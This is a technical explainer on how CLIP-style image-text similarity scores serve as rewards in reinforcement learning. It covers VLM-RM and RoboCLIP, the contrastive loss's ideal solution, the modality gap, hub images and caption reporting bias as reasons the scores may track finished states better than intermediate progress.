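# How CLIP-style rewards score end states and intermediate progress

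## How a match between image and text becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a CLIP-style reward is a score for how well a picture or video of an agent matches a sentence that describes its task. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a contrastive encoder, a pair of neural networks that turn images and sentences into vectors. Training moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Researchers were using CLIP-style rewards to train simulated robots by 2022, and still do. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the method to reward simulated robots, and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), on autonomous driving, presents the same formula as the usual way to get a reward from a vision-language model. Several groups have reported that the score may identify a finished task but is a poor guide to whether an unfinished one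 is getting closer to completion.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that picks its actions is the policy. One attempt at the task is an episode, and training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode:

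$$g = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The observation may be only a camera image, while the underlying state (such as joint angles or the position of a drawer) is hidden.

The simplest reward is sparse. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the standard definition, which is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 at every other moment. This reward is easy to specify but hard to learn from. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't show whether an action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work. On a long task, an agent that starts out moving at random may never receive a 1. A dense reward gives the agent a score at every step, and adding one to a sparse reward to speed up learning is called reward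 shaping.

Dense rewards take work to write. For a robot that must lift an object, *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests a reward proportional to the object's height, but notes that this height is hard to obtain without access to the full state. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of building a house in a simulated world, where even the test for success is difficult to express in code. Hand-written rewards also differed between versions of Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. *Meta-World+* (2025) attributes mistaken conclusions about which learning algorithms work best to that inconsistency.

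A reward written in plain language would avoid most of this. The user types a sentence, and one general model scores every task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 reward models for robots, describes the field as moving from rewards made separately for each task to reusable ones that take the task as an input. It counts the two methods described below among the early examples. Safety was also a motive. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), written for the research organization FAR.AI, presents its version as a toy model of schemes in which one pretrained model oversees another.

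### How CLIP learns from captions

For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from public sources online, along with the text that came with each one, usually a full sentence describing the image in some way. They searched with 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query.

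Their first attempt trained a network to predict each caption word for word, which proved slow. They switched to an easier problem: given a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, pick out which text belongs to which image. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of text $j$, both scaled to length one. The similarity score $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between them, and training lowers the loss

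$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, and the second is the probability of the right image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each image has one right text and 32,767 wrong ones.

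Without further training, the finished encoder can score images and sentences that were not in its training data. This literature calls that "zero-shot." Accuracy depends on how the text is worded. Single words were rare among the training texts, and Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}" instead of the bare label raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, by 1.3%. Rewards written for CLIP are also sensitive to wording.

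### VLM-RM: a reward at every step

The plainest CLIP-style reward comes from Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They call the method VLM-RM, for vision-language model as reward model. Let $v$ be the vector that the text encoder gives for the task sentence, and let $u(s)$ be the vector that the image encoder gives for the simulator's picture of state $s$. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

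$$R(s) = \cos\big(u(s), v\big) = \frac{u(s)\cdot v}{|u(s)|\,|v|}$$

Neither encoder changes while the agent learns. (An optional refinement, goal-baseline regularization, uses a second sentence describing the scene in its neutral state.)

Their main experiment used a simulated humanoid and sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Training ran as a loop:

1. Before anything else, the text encoder computes the vector of the sentence, once.
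2. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores each step without a reward.
3. When enough steps have piled up (3,200 in the humanoid runs), the simulator's pictures of them go through the image encoder as one batch.
4. Each stored step receives its cosine as the reward and moves to a second store.
5. A standard learning algorithm, here soft actor-critic, updates the policy from the second store, and the agent goes back to acting.

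The humanoid runs lasted 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps. Nothing in the loop refers to the true state of the task. To keep it that way in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the researchers removed the standard rule that ends the episode when the pole falls. With that rule, any positive reward would teach the agent to keep the pole up.

Each sentence describes a condition rather than giving a command, such as "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" or "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". The humanoid tasks are postures that the robot has to reach and then hold. A human judge counted an episode as a success if the robot was in the right posture for at least half of the steps. Success on these tasks depends heavily on whether the score is highest when the robot is in the right posture. The tasks are a weaker test of whether the score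 rises through a sequence of distinct stages, such as reaching for a handle, gripping it and pulling.

Other groups use the same cosine differently. Fu and colleagues, and later Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, add it to a sparse reward, $r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_t^{\text{CLIP}}$, where the weight $\rho$ sets how much the CLIP part counts. This is reward shaping, and here the behavior of the score between start and finish matters most. Baumli and colleagues go the other way and turn the score into a sparse reward. They compare the picture with the right goal $l$ and with a set of other goals $l'$, convert the similarities into a probability, and pay 1 only if it passes a threshold $\beta$:

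$$p = \frac{e^{s(o,l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s(o,l')/\tau}}, \qquad r = 1 \text{ if } p > \beta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $s(o,l)$ is the similarity score between image $o$ and goal $l$, and the sum also includes the correct goal. If the score is flat below the threshold, that doesn't affect this reward, because it ignores everything below the threshold.

### RoboCLIP: one payment at the end

Despite its name, the main version of RoboCLIP does not use CLIP. Sontakke and colleagues wanted to score the whole movement, so they took S3D, a video network with a matching text encoder. The agent finishes an episode of 128 observations. The program thins these out to 32 frames, the length S3D expects, and crops each frame around its center. S3D turns the 32 frames into one vector $z^v$. The task description becomes a second vector $z^d$, and the description can be a sentence, such as "robot closing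 green drawer", or a video of somebody doing the task. The reward is the product of the two:

$$r(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \neq T \\ z^d \cdot z^v & t = T \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the last step. This is a plain dot product, so the lengths of the vectors affect it as well as the angle between them. The policy itself works from the simulator's exact state, and only the reward depends on pixels.

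Two features of this design limit what RoboCLIP can show about captions and progress. The first is the data used to train S3D. It comes from *HowTo100M* (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 1.22 million narrated how-to videos covering more than 23,000 tasks. The videos are cut into 136 million clips, each paired with the subtitle line that runs during it. The text is therefore what somebody said while sanding wood or kneading dough, rather than a caption written for a photograph, and it often doesn't match the video. In 400 pairs checked by hand, only 51% of the clips showed at least one object or action that the speaker mentioned. People often describe a step before or after they perform it, and they skip steps that are obvious on screen. *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (Miech, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) gives a way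 to train S3D on such data. Each training clip lasts 3.2 seconds and comes with at most 16 words, and the loss allows for the difference in timing by accepting several lines spoken around the same time as possible matches.

Narration of this kind should describe the middle of a task in much more detail than photo captions do. If CLIP scores the middle of a task poorly because it was trained on captions, S3D should score it better. But comparing the two models would not show whether captions are the cause, because S3D also processes 32 frames while CLIP processes one, and either difference could explain a better result.

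The second feature is when the reward is given. By design, RoboCLIP gives zero reward until the last step of an episode, so a flat reward before then is not evidence about its encoder, S3D. With the published reward, one can test only whether better whole episodes get higher scores. Feeding S3D half-finished attempts and plotting the results would test S3D, not the RoboCLIP reward.

### The claim and its rivals

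The claim about CLIP-style rewards has three parts, and they can be true or false separately.

The score peaks at canonical end states, meaning finished states that look the way people usually photograph and caption them, such as a wide-open door or a kneeling figure. On the way there, the score is either flat, hardly changing as the task advances, or noisy, changing for reasons unrelated to the task. Fu and colleagues call the reward "fuzzy", meaning that it is right about the broad content of a scene but wrong about details. Zhou and colleagues list "lack of progress awareness" among its three main faults because they found that the score often drops as the robot nears its goal.

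The third part of the claim is that web captions make the score flat before the result appears. Baumli and colleagues come closest to saying this. They trained agents to open apps on an emulated Android phone and found that "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better as a goal sentence than "Open [TASK]". They hypothesized that describing the successful state helps more than using an action verb because of the captions CLIP learned from. They did not test this further, and their thresholded reward could not have shown what the score does halfway through a task. Even if captions explain why describing the result works better, it does not follow that they make the score flat before the result. Captions also describe actions. Radford and colleagues found CLIP strong at recognizing actions in video, and speculated that models learn verbs better from captions than from ImageNet's labels, which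 are mostly nouns.

*Reward-Zero* also words its goals as end states ("The cabinet drawer is fully open"), but for a different reason. The paper reports that when generative vision-language models, which answer in text, were given a command in the prompt, they repeated the goal in their description of the scene before the robot had done anything. So this wording is not by itself evidence about CLIP's captions.

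Besides captions, there are three possible explanations for inaccurate rewards. One is that simulators draw clean, artificial scenes, while CLIP learned from images on the web. Fu and colleagues attribute the inaccurate rewards mainly to this "domain shift". Rocamonde and colleagues conjectured that CLIP rewards work better in photorealistic scenes, and tested this by redrawing their environments with more realistic textures. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) uses "domain shift" for a mismatch in how actions and the environment's dynamics appear, which better textures would not fix.

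Another explanation is that the encoders are too weak to register small differences. Rocamonde and colleagues suspected this when the humanoid failed to learn "arms crossed" and "hands on hips", both of which look much like ordinary standing. *Reward-Zero* gives a more concrete example, a task where the robot pushes a peg into a hole. The peg is about 7 pixels across in the image that reaches CLIP, small enough to fit inside one of the 32-pixel-wide patches into which this version of CLIP divides its input.

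The last difficulty is that a single frame doesn't show the direction of motion. A half-open drawer looks the same whether it is opening or closing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue in their survey that progress depends on history and that one image may not contain that information. Sontakke and colleagues tried ordinary CLIP on the final frame of each episode and got no useful signal, which they attributed to the missing information about motion.

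Each explanation predicts something that the others do not:

| Explanation | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Web captions | With pictures and model size held fixed, training on text about half-finished states makes the score rise along the way | The score stays flat after such training, or is flat even across stages that people often caption |
| Unrealistic images | Real footage of the same attempt gives a steadily rising score | Real footage gives the same flat or noisy curve |
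| Weak encoders | A larger or sharper encoder, trained on the same captions, restores the rise | A simple classifier can read progress off the image vectors, although the similarity score misses it |
| No time in one frame | The score fails mainly where one frame could belong to two different stages, and adding frames repairs it | The score also fails where one frame settles the matter, as with how far a drawer has moved in a task that only opens it |

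In practice, a single change often alters two of these at once. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP and found that the larger ones did better, but the smallest was OpenAI's original model, while the other three were trained on a different and much larger set of captions. Only the comparison among those three isolates the effect of size. One explanation can also contribute to another. If hardly any captions distinguish a drawer that is a third open from one that is half open, training does little to make the image encoder separate them, so what looks like a weak encoder is partly an effect of the captions.

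## What a caption-similarity score measures in theory

CLIP's training loss has a known best solution, which gives the similarity score an exact meaning in the ideal case. The score for an image and a sentence depends on how much more likely people are to write that sentence for that image than for images in general. It does not measure how far an agent is from finishing its task.

### The ideal score

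Let $s(i,t)$ be the similarity score of image $i$ and text $t$. In the text-picking half of the loss, the model gives each caption $t_k$ in a batch of $N$ the probability $e^{s(i,t_k)/\tau}\big/\sum_j e^{s(i,t_j)/\tau}$ of being the right one for $i$. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) works out the best solution for losses of this form. Applied to images and captions, the argument is as follows.

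1. One caption in the batch comes from those that people write for image $i$, with probabilities $p(t|i)$. The other $N-1$ come from the whole stock of captions, with probabilities $p(t)$.
2. Somebody who knew all these probabilities could use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that caption $k$ is the right one:

$$P(k) = \frac{p(t_k|i)\prod_{l\neq k}p(t_l)}{\sum_j p(t_j|i)\prod_{l\neq j}p(t_l)} = \frac{p(t_k|i)/p(t_k)}{\sum_j p(t_j|i)/p(t_j)}$$

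(Dividing top and bottom by the product of all the $p(t_l)$ gives the right-hand form.)

3. The loss is lowest when the model's fraction equals this chance, which happens when $e^{s(i,t)/\tau}$ is proportional to $p(t|i)/p(t)$.

The size of the batch makes no difference to the result. But the text-picking half leaves something open. Adding the same amount to an image's scores with every caption changes nothing, because the amount cancels in the fraction, so each image could have an arbitrary offset of its own. That would ruin a reward, which compares different images under one sentence. The image-picking half closes the gap. It tolerates an offset for each text but not for each image, and only a single constant satisfies both halves. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, give the solution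 for the full loss, which in this notation is

$$s(i,t) = \tau\left[\log\frac{p(t|i)}{p(t)} + C\right].$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the caption. It is zero if the image doesn't change how likely the caption is, and negative if the image makes the caption less likely. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of ratio for SigLIP, a similar encoder that learns by judging each pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

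The task sentence $t$ is fixed during a task, so $p(t)$ is constant. An ideal CLIP-style reward therefore changes only with $p(t|i)$, the probability that someone captioning the current camera image $i$ would write that sentence.

The loss could measure progress if it were given different pairs. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) pairs a state and an action with a state that the agent reached later. The ideal score then contains the log probability of reaching a given goal from that state and action, which depends on how near the goal is. One version uses only half of the loss, which leaves an arbitrary offset for each state and action, so the paper adds a penalty to keep that offset from misleading the agent. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, describes a related result for LIV, a method that combines CLIP's loss with one that teaches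 an encoder how close each video frame is to a goal. The second loss becomes exactly CLIP's if every training video is reduced to a single captioned frame of the goal, which removes all the frames before the goal.

### A drawer with invented numbers

Let the task be to open a drawer, and the sentence "an open drawer". For two images $i_1$ and $i_2$, the constant and $p(t)$ drop out, and the difference in score is

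$$s(i_2,t)-s(i_1,t) = \tau \log\frac{p(t|i_2)}{p(t|i_1)}.$$

CLIP's final temperature $\tau$ is about 0.01. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the scale $1/\tau$ at 100, because larger values made training unstable. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the final value as 1/100, which is at that limit.

The table shows three ways people might use the caption. The chances are invented, and each is relative to the chance for a shut drawer.

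| How people use "an open drawer" | Quantity | Shut | Quarter open | Half open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only for a fully open drawer | Relative chance | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 20 |
| | Rise in cosine | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| For any drawer with a visible gap | Relative chance | 1 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| | Rise in cosine | 0 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| More often the wider it is, by a constant factor | Relative chance | 1 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 20 |
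| | Rise in cosine | 0 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.030 |

With the first habit, 91% of the score's rise comes in the second half of the task, which is the pattern critics of CLIP-style rewards describe. With the second habit, 90% of the rise comes in the first quarter, so an agent rewarded this way would get most of its credit for a drawer that is slightly ajar. Only the third habit makes the score rise in proportion to the opening, and it is a strange habit, since each further centimeter would have to multiply the chance of the caption by the same factor.

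So the theory predicts a jump wherever people change their words. The score stays flat and then peaks if they change them at the finish, but saturates if they change them early. The peak can even fall before the end, because the probabilities of all possible captions for an image add up to one, so when some captions become more likely, others must become less likely. Suppose a fully open drawer shows a pile of socks, and people start writing about the socks. If that halves the probability of "an open drawer", the cosine falls by 0.007 in the last stretch of a perfectly executed task. A caption that names the action, such as "someone opening a drawer", might well score highest halfway, with a hand on the handle and the drawer partly out.

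The first habit also suggests why a flat score would be noisy. Suppose the encoder's cosines can be slightly too high or too low. The ideal scores for a shut drawer and a half-open one are less than 0.003 apart, so errors of 0.0013 in opposite directions are enough to make them equal. Errors would have to reach 0.015 to do the same for a shut drawer and a fully open one. The same encoder can therefore be reliable for judging whether the task is finished but useless for ranking the earlier stages.

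### The small range of cosine values

CLIP's cosine similarities cover only a small part of the scale from −1 to 1, so a rise of 0.03 is larger than it looks. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used the cosine to grade image captions. They never saw a negative value, and values generally ran from about 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1.

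The useful part of the range is narrower still. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026) scored pictures that evoke a concept without showing it. Most scored between 0.20 and 0.25, while pictures that show the concept directly score closer to 0.30. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) paired video frames with what somebody was saying at the time and tested whether CLIP could pick the right match out of four. CLIP almost always failed on pairs with low cosine similarity and almost always succeeded on pairs with high similarity. The study puts the threshold for a good match between 0.24 and 0.26.

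Under the ideal formula with a scale of 100, each increase of 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the chance of the caption by about 2.7, and an increase of 0.1 multiplies it by about 22,000. Going from 0.225, where the indirect pictures peak, to 0.30 would multiply it by about 1,800. The factor of 20 for the drawer is modest by comparison, and the factor of 1.3 for opening it halfway is close to no change. Multiplying the reward by 100 would produce larger numbers but wouldn't make the drawer's effect stand out more, because score changes unrelated to the drawer would grow by the same factor.

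The level of the score means little either. According to *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), this kind of loss determines the ratio of probabilities only up to an unknown factor, the constant $C$ above. A cosine of 0.25 doesn't mean that a task is a quarter done, or even that the caption is more likely than average.

Cosines stay so low partly because CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of its vector space, which is known as the modality gap. In 5,000 captioned photos from MS-COCO, a standard dataset, Liang and colleagues found a distance of 0.82 between the center of the image vectors and the center of the text vectors, all of which have length one. Random pairs of these photos had an average cosine of 0.47, so two unrelated photos are usually closer to each other than a photo is to its own caption.

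Researchers disagree about the cause of the modality gap. Liang and colleagues found that the gap exists before any training, in networks with random weights, and that the contrastive loss then preserves it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) attributes the gap to the loss, which can push mismatched pairs apart by moving all images away from all texts. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that the gap comes from vectors that don't use all their dimensions, and that neither the temperature nor the narrowness of the two regions is directly responsible.

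For a reward this dispute matters less than one might expect. Let $m$ be the average image vector, $u$ the vector of the current image and $v$ that of the task sentence. Then

$$u\cdot v = m\cdot v + (u-m)\cdot v,$$

and the first term is the same for every image. It lowers the whole curve and leaves its shape alone.

### Where real encoders depart from the ideal

Some evidence suggests that real scores behave roughly like the ideal ones. Uchiyama and colleagues treated CLIP's score for "A photo of pets" as a measure of how much more likely an image would be in a collection of pet photos than in general web data. They used it to give such images more weight in training a new CLIP model. Partway through training, the new model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate on a test of pet breeds than one trained without the weights. But they had to lower the scale from almost 100 to 10 to avoid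 numerical overflow, and they used the score only for the coarse distinction between pets and other subjects. The experiment supports the formula for what a picture is about, but doesn't show whether it holds for differences as small as a few centimeters in how far a drawer is open.

Finite vectors cannot match the ideal scores exactly. The ideal scores for $N$ images and their $N$ captions form a table with a row for each image and a column for each caption. The table's rank is, loosely, the number of independent patterns in it. Uesaka and colleagues point out that dot products of vectors with $d$ numbers, plus a constant, can only produce tables of rank at most $d+1$. Hessel and colleagues used a version of CLIP with $d = 512$. Captions for web images surely have more than 513 independent patterns, so some of the scores must be wrong. The loss penalizes errors that cause the model to confuse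 captions in a batch. A difference of 1.3 to 1 in the chance of one caption barely affects the loss, so errors plausibly collect in places like the first half of the drawer's travel.

The practical effect of the limit on rank is less clear. Uesaka and colleagues replaced each vector with a weighted set of vectors, and the dot product with a more flexible similarity function that can in principle get arbitrarily close to the ideal. With 12 million training pairs, average accuracy on 13 classification tests rose from 77.9% to 79.1% when they trained a simple classifier on the image vectors. In a smaller experiment, a variant that kept the plain dot product did as well at zero-shot classification as the flexible one (27.3% and 27.0%), so the gain may not come from escaping the limit. None of these tests, which involve naming flowers, cars or dishes, measures whether a model can put the stages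 of one event in order.

A more visible departure is that some images score high with many captions that don't describe them. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, used CLIP to find the best MS-COCO photo for each caption. Each photo has only a few correct captions, but one photo ranked first for 162 captions. Researchers call such images hubs. At the other extreme, *NeighborRetr* (2025) reports that many images are seldom among the 15 nearest to any caption.

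The ideal formula leaves limited room for hubs. Averaged over all captions, $p(t|i)/p(t)$ is 1 for every image, so no image can score above average for every caption. A vague picture, which makes no caption much more or less likely, would outscore pictures of clearly different things, but it shouldn't outscore the photo that the caption describes. In real CLIP models, hubs do outscore the described photo often enough to matter. Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted from each image's scores a correction based on its average similarity to the captions nearest to it in a reference set. This raised the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right photo first from 30.4% to 37.5%, and reduced the worst hub from 162 captions to 48.

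Real encoders effectively keep some of the per-image offset that the full loss should have removed. For a robot, this offset could change as the arm moves or a shadow falls across the scene, and the change would look the same as progress. VLM-RM's plain cosine reward does not correct for this. The thresholded reward of Baumli and colleagues partly does, because it compares several goal sentences on the same image, which cancels whatever the image adds to all of their scores. Using video does not by itself solve the problem, since *Balance Act* (2023) found hubs in several video-text encoders too.

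Sentences have offsets too. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that CLIP gives higher scores to more frequent words, although the ideal formula divides by how common a caption is. These offsets affect rewards that compare sentences, like that of Baumli and colleagues, but not rewards that use the same sentence throughout.

The loss is an average over training pairs, so the formula doesn't determine the score for images unlike any in the training data. Uesaka and colleagues prove their guarantees for images that have some probability under the training distribution, and Uchiyama and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the ratios in new data equal those in the training data. A plain rendering of a robot arm in front of a gray box may be far from anything that people have captioned, and hardly anybody has written "robot closing green drawer" under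 a photo. For such inputs, the score depends on how the network extrapolates, and it could be flat, jagged or smoothly rising. The theory therefore supports the caption explanation best for realistic footage of familiar events, and least for the simulators in which researchers have mostly tested these rewards.

### Typical pictures

The claim about CLIP-style rewards also says that scores peak at canonical end states. The formula alone gives no preference to the views that people usually photograph. By the rules of probability,

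$$\frac{p(t|i)}{p(t)} = \frac{p(i|t)}{p(i)},$$

where $p(i)$ is how common the image is and $p(i|t)$ how common it is among images with the caption $t$. Suppose that a catalog view of an open drawer is a thousand times more common than a view from under the desk, both overall and among photos captioned "an open drawer". The factor of a thousand cancels, and the two views get the same score. A typical view scores higher only if people are readier to use the caption for it, or if the trained encoder departs from the ideal in a way that favors it.

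Research on the geometry of CLIP's vectors has found that they reflect, to some degree, how typical a picture is. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that before CLIP scales its vectors to length one, those for MS-COCO images and captions form two thin ellipsoidal shells centered away from the origin. Two of the 512 numbers in a vector are enough to tell with perfect accuracy whether it belongs to an image or a caption. Levi and Gilboa measure how common a picture is by its conformity, which is its average cosine with all the other pictures in a set. High-conformity photos show scenes that could be anywhere, while low-conformity photos tend to show a distinctive person or object.

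Levi and Gilboa explain the pattern by a flaw in the training signal. A batch may contain two photos of ordinary street scenes, each of which fits the other's caption, but the loss counts the swapped pairs as wrong. This happens most with common subjects. The model can reduce the penalty by placing those images near the average vector, where their similarities to everything are more alike. To check this, they moved the image vectors toward the origin. The loss fell for pairs that CLIP matched correctly and rose for those it got wrong, and the total was lowest near the vectors' original positions.

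The evidence that common subjects lie nearer the average is weaker. Conformity has a correlation of 0.9998 with closeness to the average vector, but this is almost true by definition, since averaging an image's cosines with many others is nearly the same as taking its cosine with their average. The correlation doesn't show that high-conformity images were frequent in CLIP's training data. In a slightly more independent check, Uchiyama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between conformity and another estimate of how probable an image is, but that estimate also comes from CLIP's vectors.

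Conformity compares images with images, whereas a reward compares an image with a sentence, so a photo can be close to the average photo and still no closer to "an open drawer". If Levi and Gilboa's explanation is right, the effect could even work against canonical end states, because images near the average get less distinct scores. Uchiyama and colleagues also estimated how far each image shifts the probabilities of captions from their usual values, and this correlated only weakly with conformity (−0.26). Conformity is thus largely separate from what the ideal score depends on. For canonical end states to score highest, people would have to use the task's words more readily when captioning them than when captioning the stages before.

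## What captions record and what encoders can tell apart

Studies of captions can show whether people use a task's words only for the finished state, and therefore what an encoder could have learned from the captions. Tests on pairs of similar images or videos show what it learned. Few researchers have tried to show that captions caused a weakness, which requires changing the training data and checking whether the weakness goes away.

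### What captioners leave out

How often people write about something doesn't match how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this mismatch reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. They explain this partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers in a conversation should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Everybody breathes, so there is little reason to mention it. People also prefer to write about what they find interesting or important.

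In one of their counts, the phrase "won the race" appeared 66,011 times, while phrases for entering, running in or taking part in the race appeared 22,512 times in total. The outcome was mentioned about three times as often as the activity that led to it, even though every winner also took part. This ratio may not carry over to household tasks, because opening a drawer isn't newsworthy in the way that winning a race is.

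Photo captions are selective too. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) looked at 500 densely labeled photos with about 8 main objects each, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015), Misra, Zitnick and colleagues built image classifiers that predict separately what is in an image and what is worth mentioning. In some cases, this doubled the performance of existing methods.

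These studies concern missing objects, but Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for missing relations, including relations in time. They searched LAION-2B, the web collection behind the OpenCLIP models, for captions with "before" or "after". About 0.9% of captions contained one of these words, compared with 3.2% for "black". They then read samples of the matches to check that the caption described a relation in time and that the image showed it. An estimated 0.2% of all captions passed the check.

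With two billion captions, 0.2% is still about four million. But Kamath and colleagues argue that such captions are harder to learn from than you would expect from their number, because a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam", while black shoes and a black horse are nearly the same color. The same is probably true of unfinished states. A half-eaten apple and a half-built house have no visible feature in common, so an encoder might have to learn what "half" means separately for each kind of object.

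People can describe time when asked, but seldom do so on their own. To test whether they leave it out because it is hard to put into words, the researchers had annotators caption the same 100 photos from MS-COCO under different instructions. Under the original MS-COCO instructions, which tell annotators not to describe what might have happened earlier or later, 2 of the 100 captions included a relation in time. Under the instructions for two newer datasets, the counts were 0 and 1. When the instructions asked for such relations, the count rose to 44. Asking for longer captions made no difference, since none of 50 captions with at least 50 words mentioned time.

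"Before" and "after" are only loosely related to task progress. "After the renovation", for example, describes a finished state. A count of finished and half-finished states would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one for captioned images. The nearest numbers come from labels that researchers assigned. *Human Hands as Probes for Interactive Object Understanding* (2021) has 1,479 open drawers and 315 closed ones from first-person kitchen videos. It has no label in between and leaves out ambiguous images. *Identifying Object States in Cooking-Related Images* (2018) uses 11 states, such as sliced, diced and peeled, and puts a potato cut in half under "other". Neither dataset can show how common intermediate states are, because neither has a separate label for them.

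Spoken narration also leaves out some intermediate steps. *Learning Multiple Object States from Actions via Large Language Models* (2024) used narration to label the states of objects in instructional videos. Goal states such as a fried egg were easier to label than intermediate ones such as a cracked egg, partly because people sometimes don't mention the steps in between. S3D, the video encoder in RoboCLIP, learned from similar narration, so it may have a milder version of the same gap.

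### Views, moments and filters

Photographers choose an angle and a moment before anyone writes a caption. ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photos, removes much of the choice of angle because online workers photographed objects from 313 categories with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the leading classifiers of the time were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Clutter caused part of the drop, since accuracy improved by 20 to 30 points when the object was cut out of its surroundings. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that a gap of at least 15 points remains.

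That remainder mixes several causes, including unfamiliar viewpoints, rotations and partly hidden objects. Experiments that rotate one object at a time better isolate the effect of rotation. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks did worst on objects turned 90° from their usual pose, whichever way the objects were turned. It adds that hiding an identifying detail, such as the face of a watch, makes recognition harder for people too. A robot's gripper in front of a drawer handle could have a similar effect.

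The ideal similarity score doesn't depend on how common a view is, so lower accuracy on rare views is a failing of real networks. But the ObjectNet results come from ordinary classifiers and concern only the view, so they don't show whether photographers wait until a task is finished to take a picture.

Web collections are also filtered. LAION, for example, excludes image-caption pairs that had a low cosine similarity under an existing CLIP model. Literal pictures of a concept tend to get higher cosines than pictures that only evoke it, so the filter favors literal captions. It would probably remove a photo of a half-set table captioned "Ten minutes before the guests arrive".

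Kamath and colleagues took their counts from the filtered collection, so the counts can't separate the filter's effect from captioners' habits. But their experiment with instructions involved no filter, and captions mentioned time just as rarely. Captioners' habits are therefore enough to produce the gap, though filtering may widen it.

### Object states

An encoder might still pick up what few captions mention. Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, tested this with frames from instructional videos in which an object changes permanently, such as an apple being sliced. For each frame, they used the encoder's similarity scores to pick one of ten descriptions, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A wrong answer could name the right object in the wrong state. In a harder version, several wrong answers did this, with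 wording chosen to confuse ("an apple that is cut").

| Encoder | Right object (%) | Right state (%) | Right state, harder version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.8 | 61.4 | 40.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 90.6 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| ALIGN | 91.0 | 62.0 | 40.3 |
| FLAVA | 96.6 | 63.3 | 56.0 |

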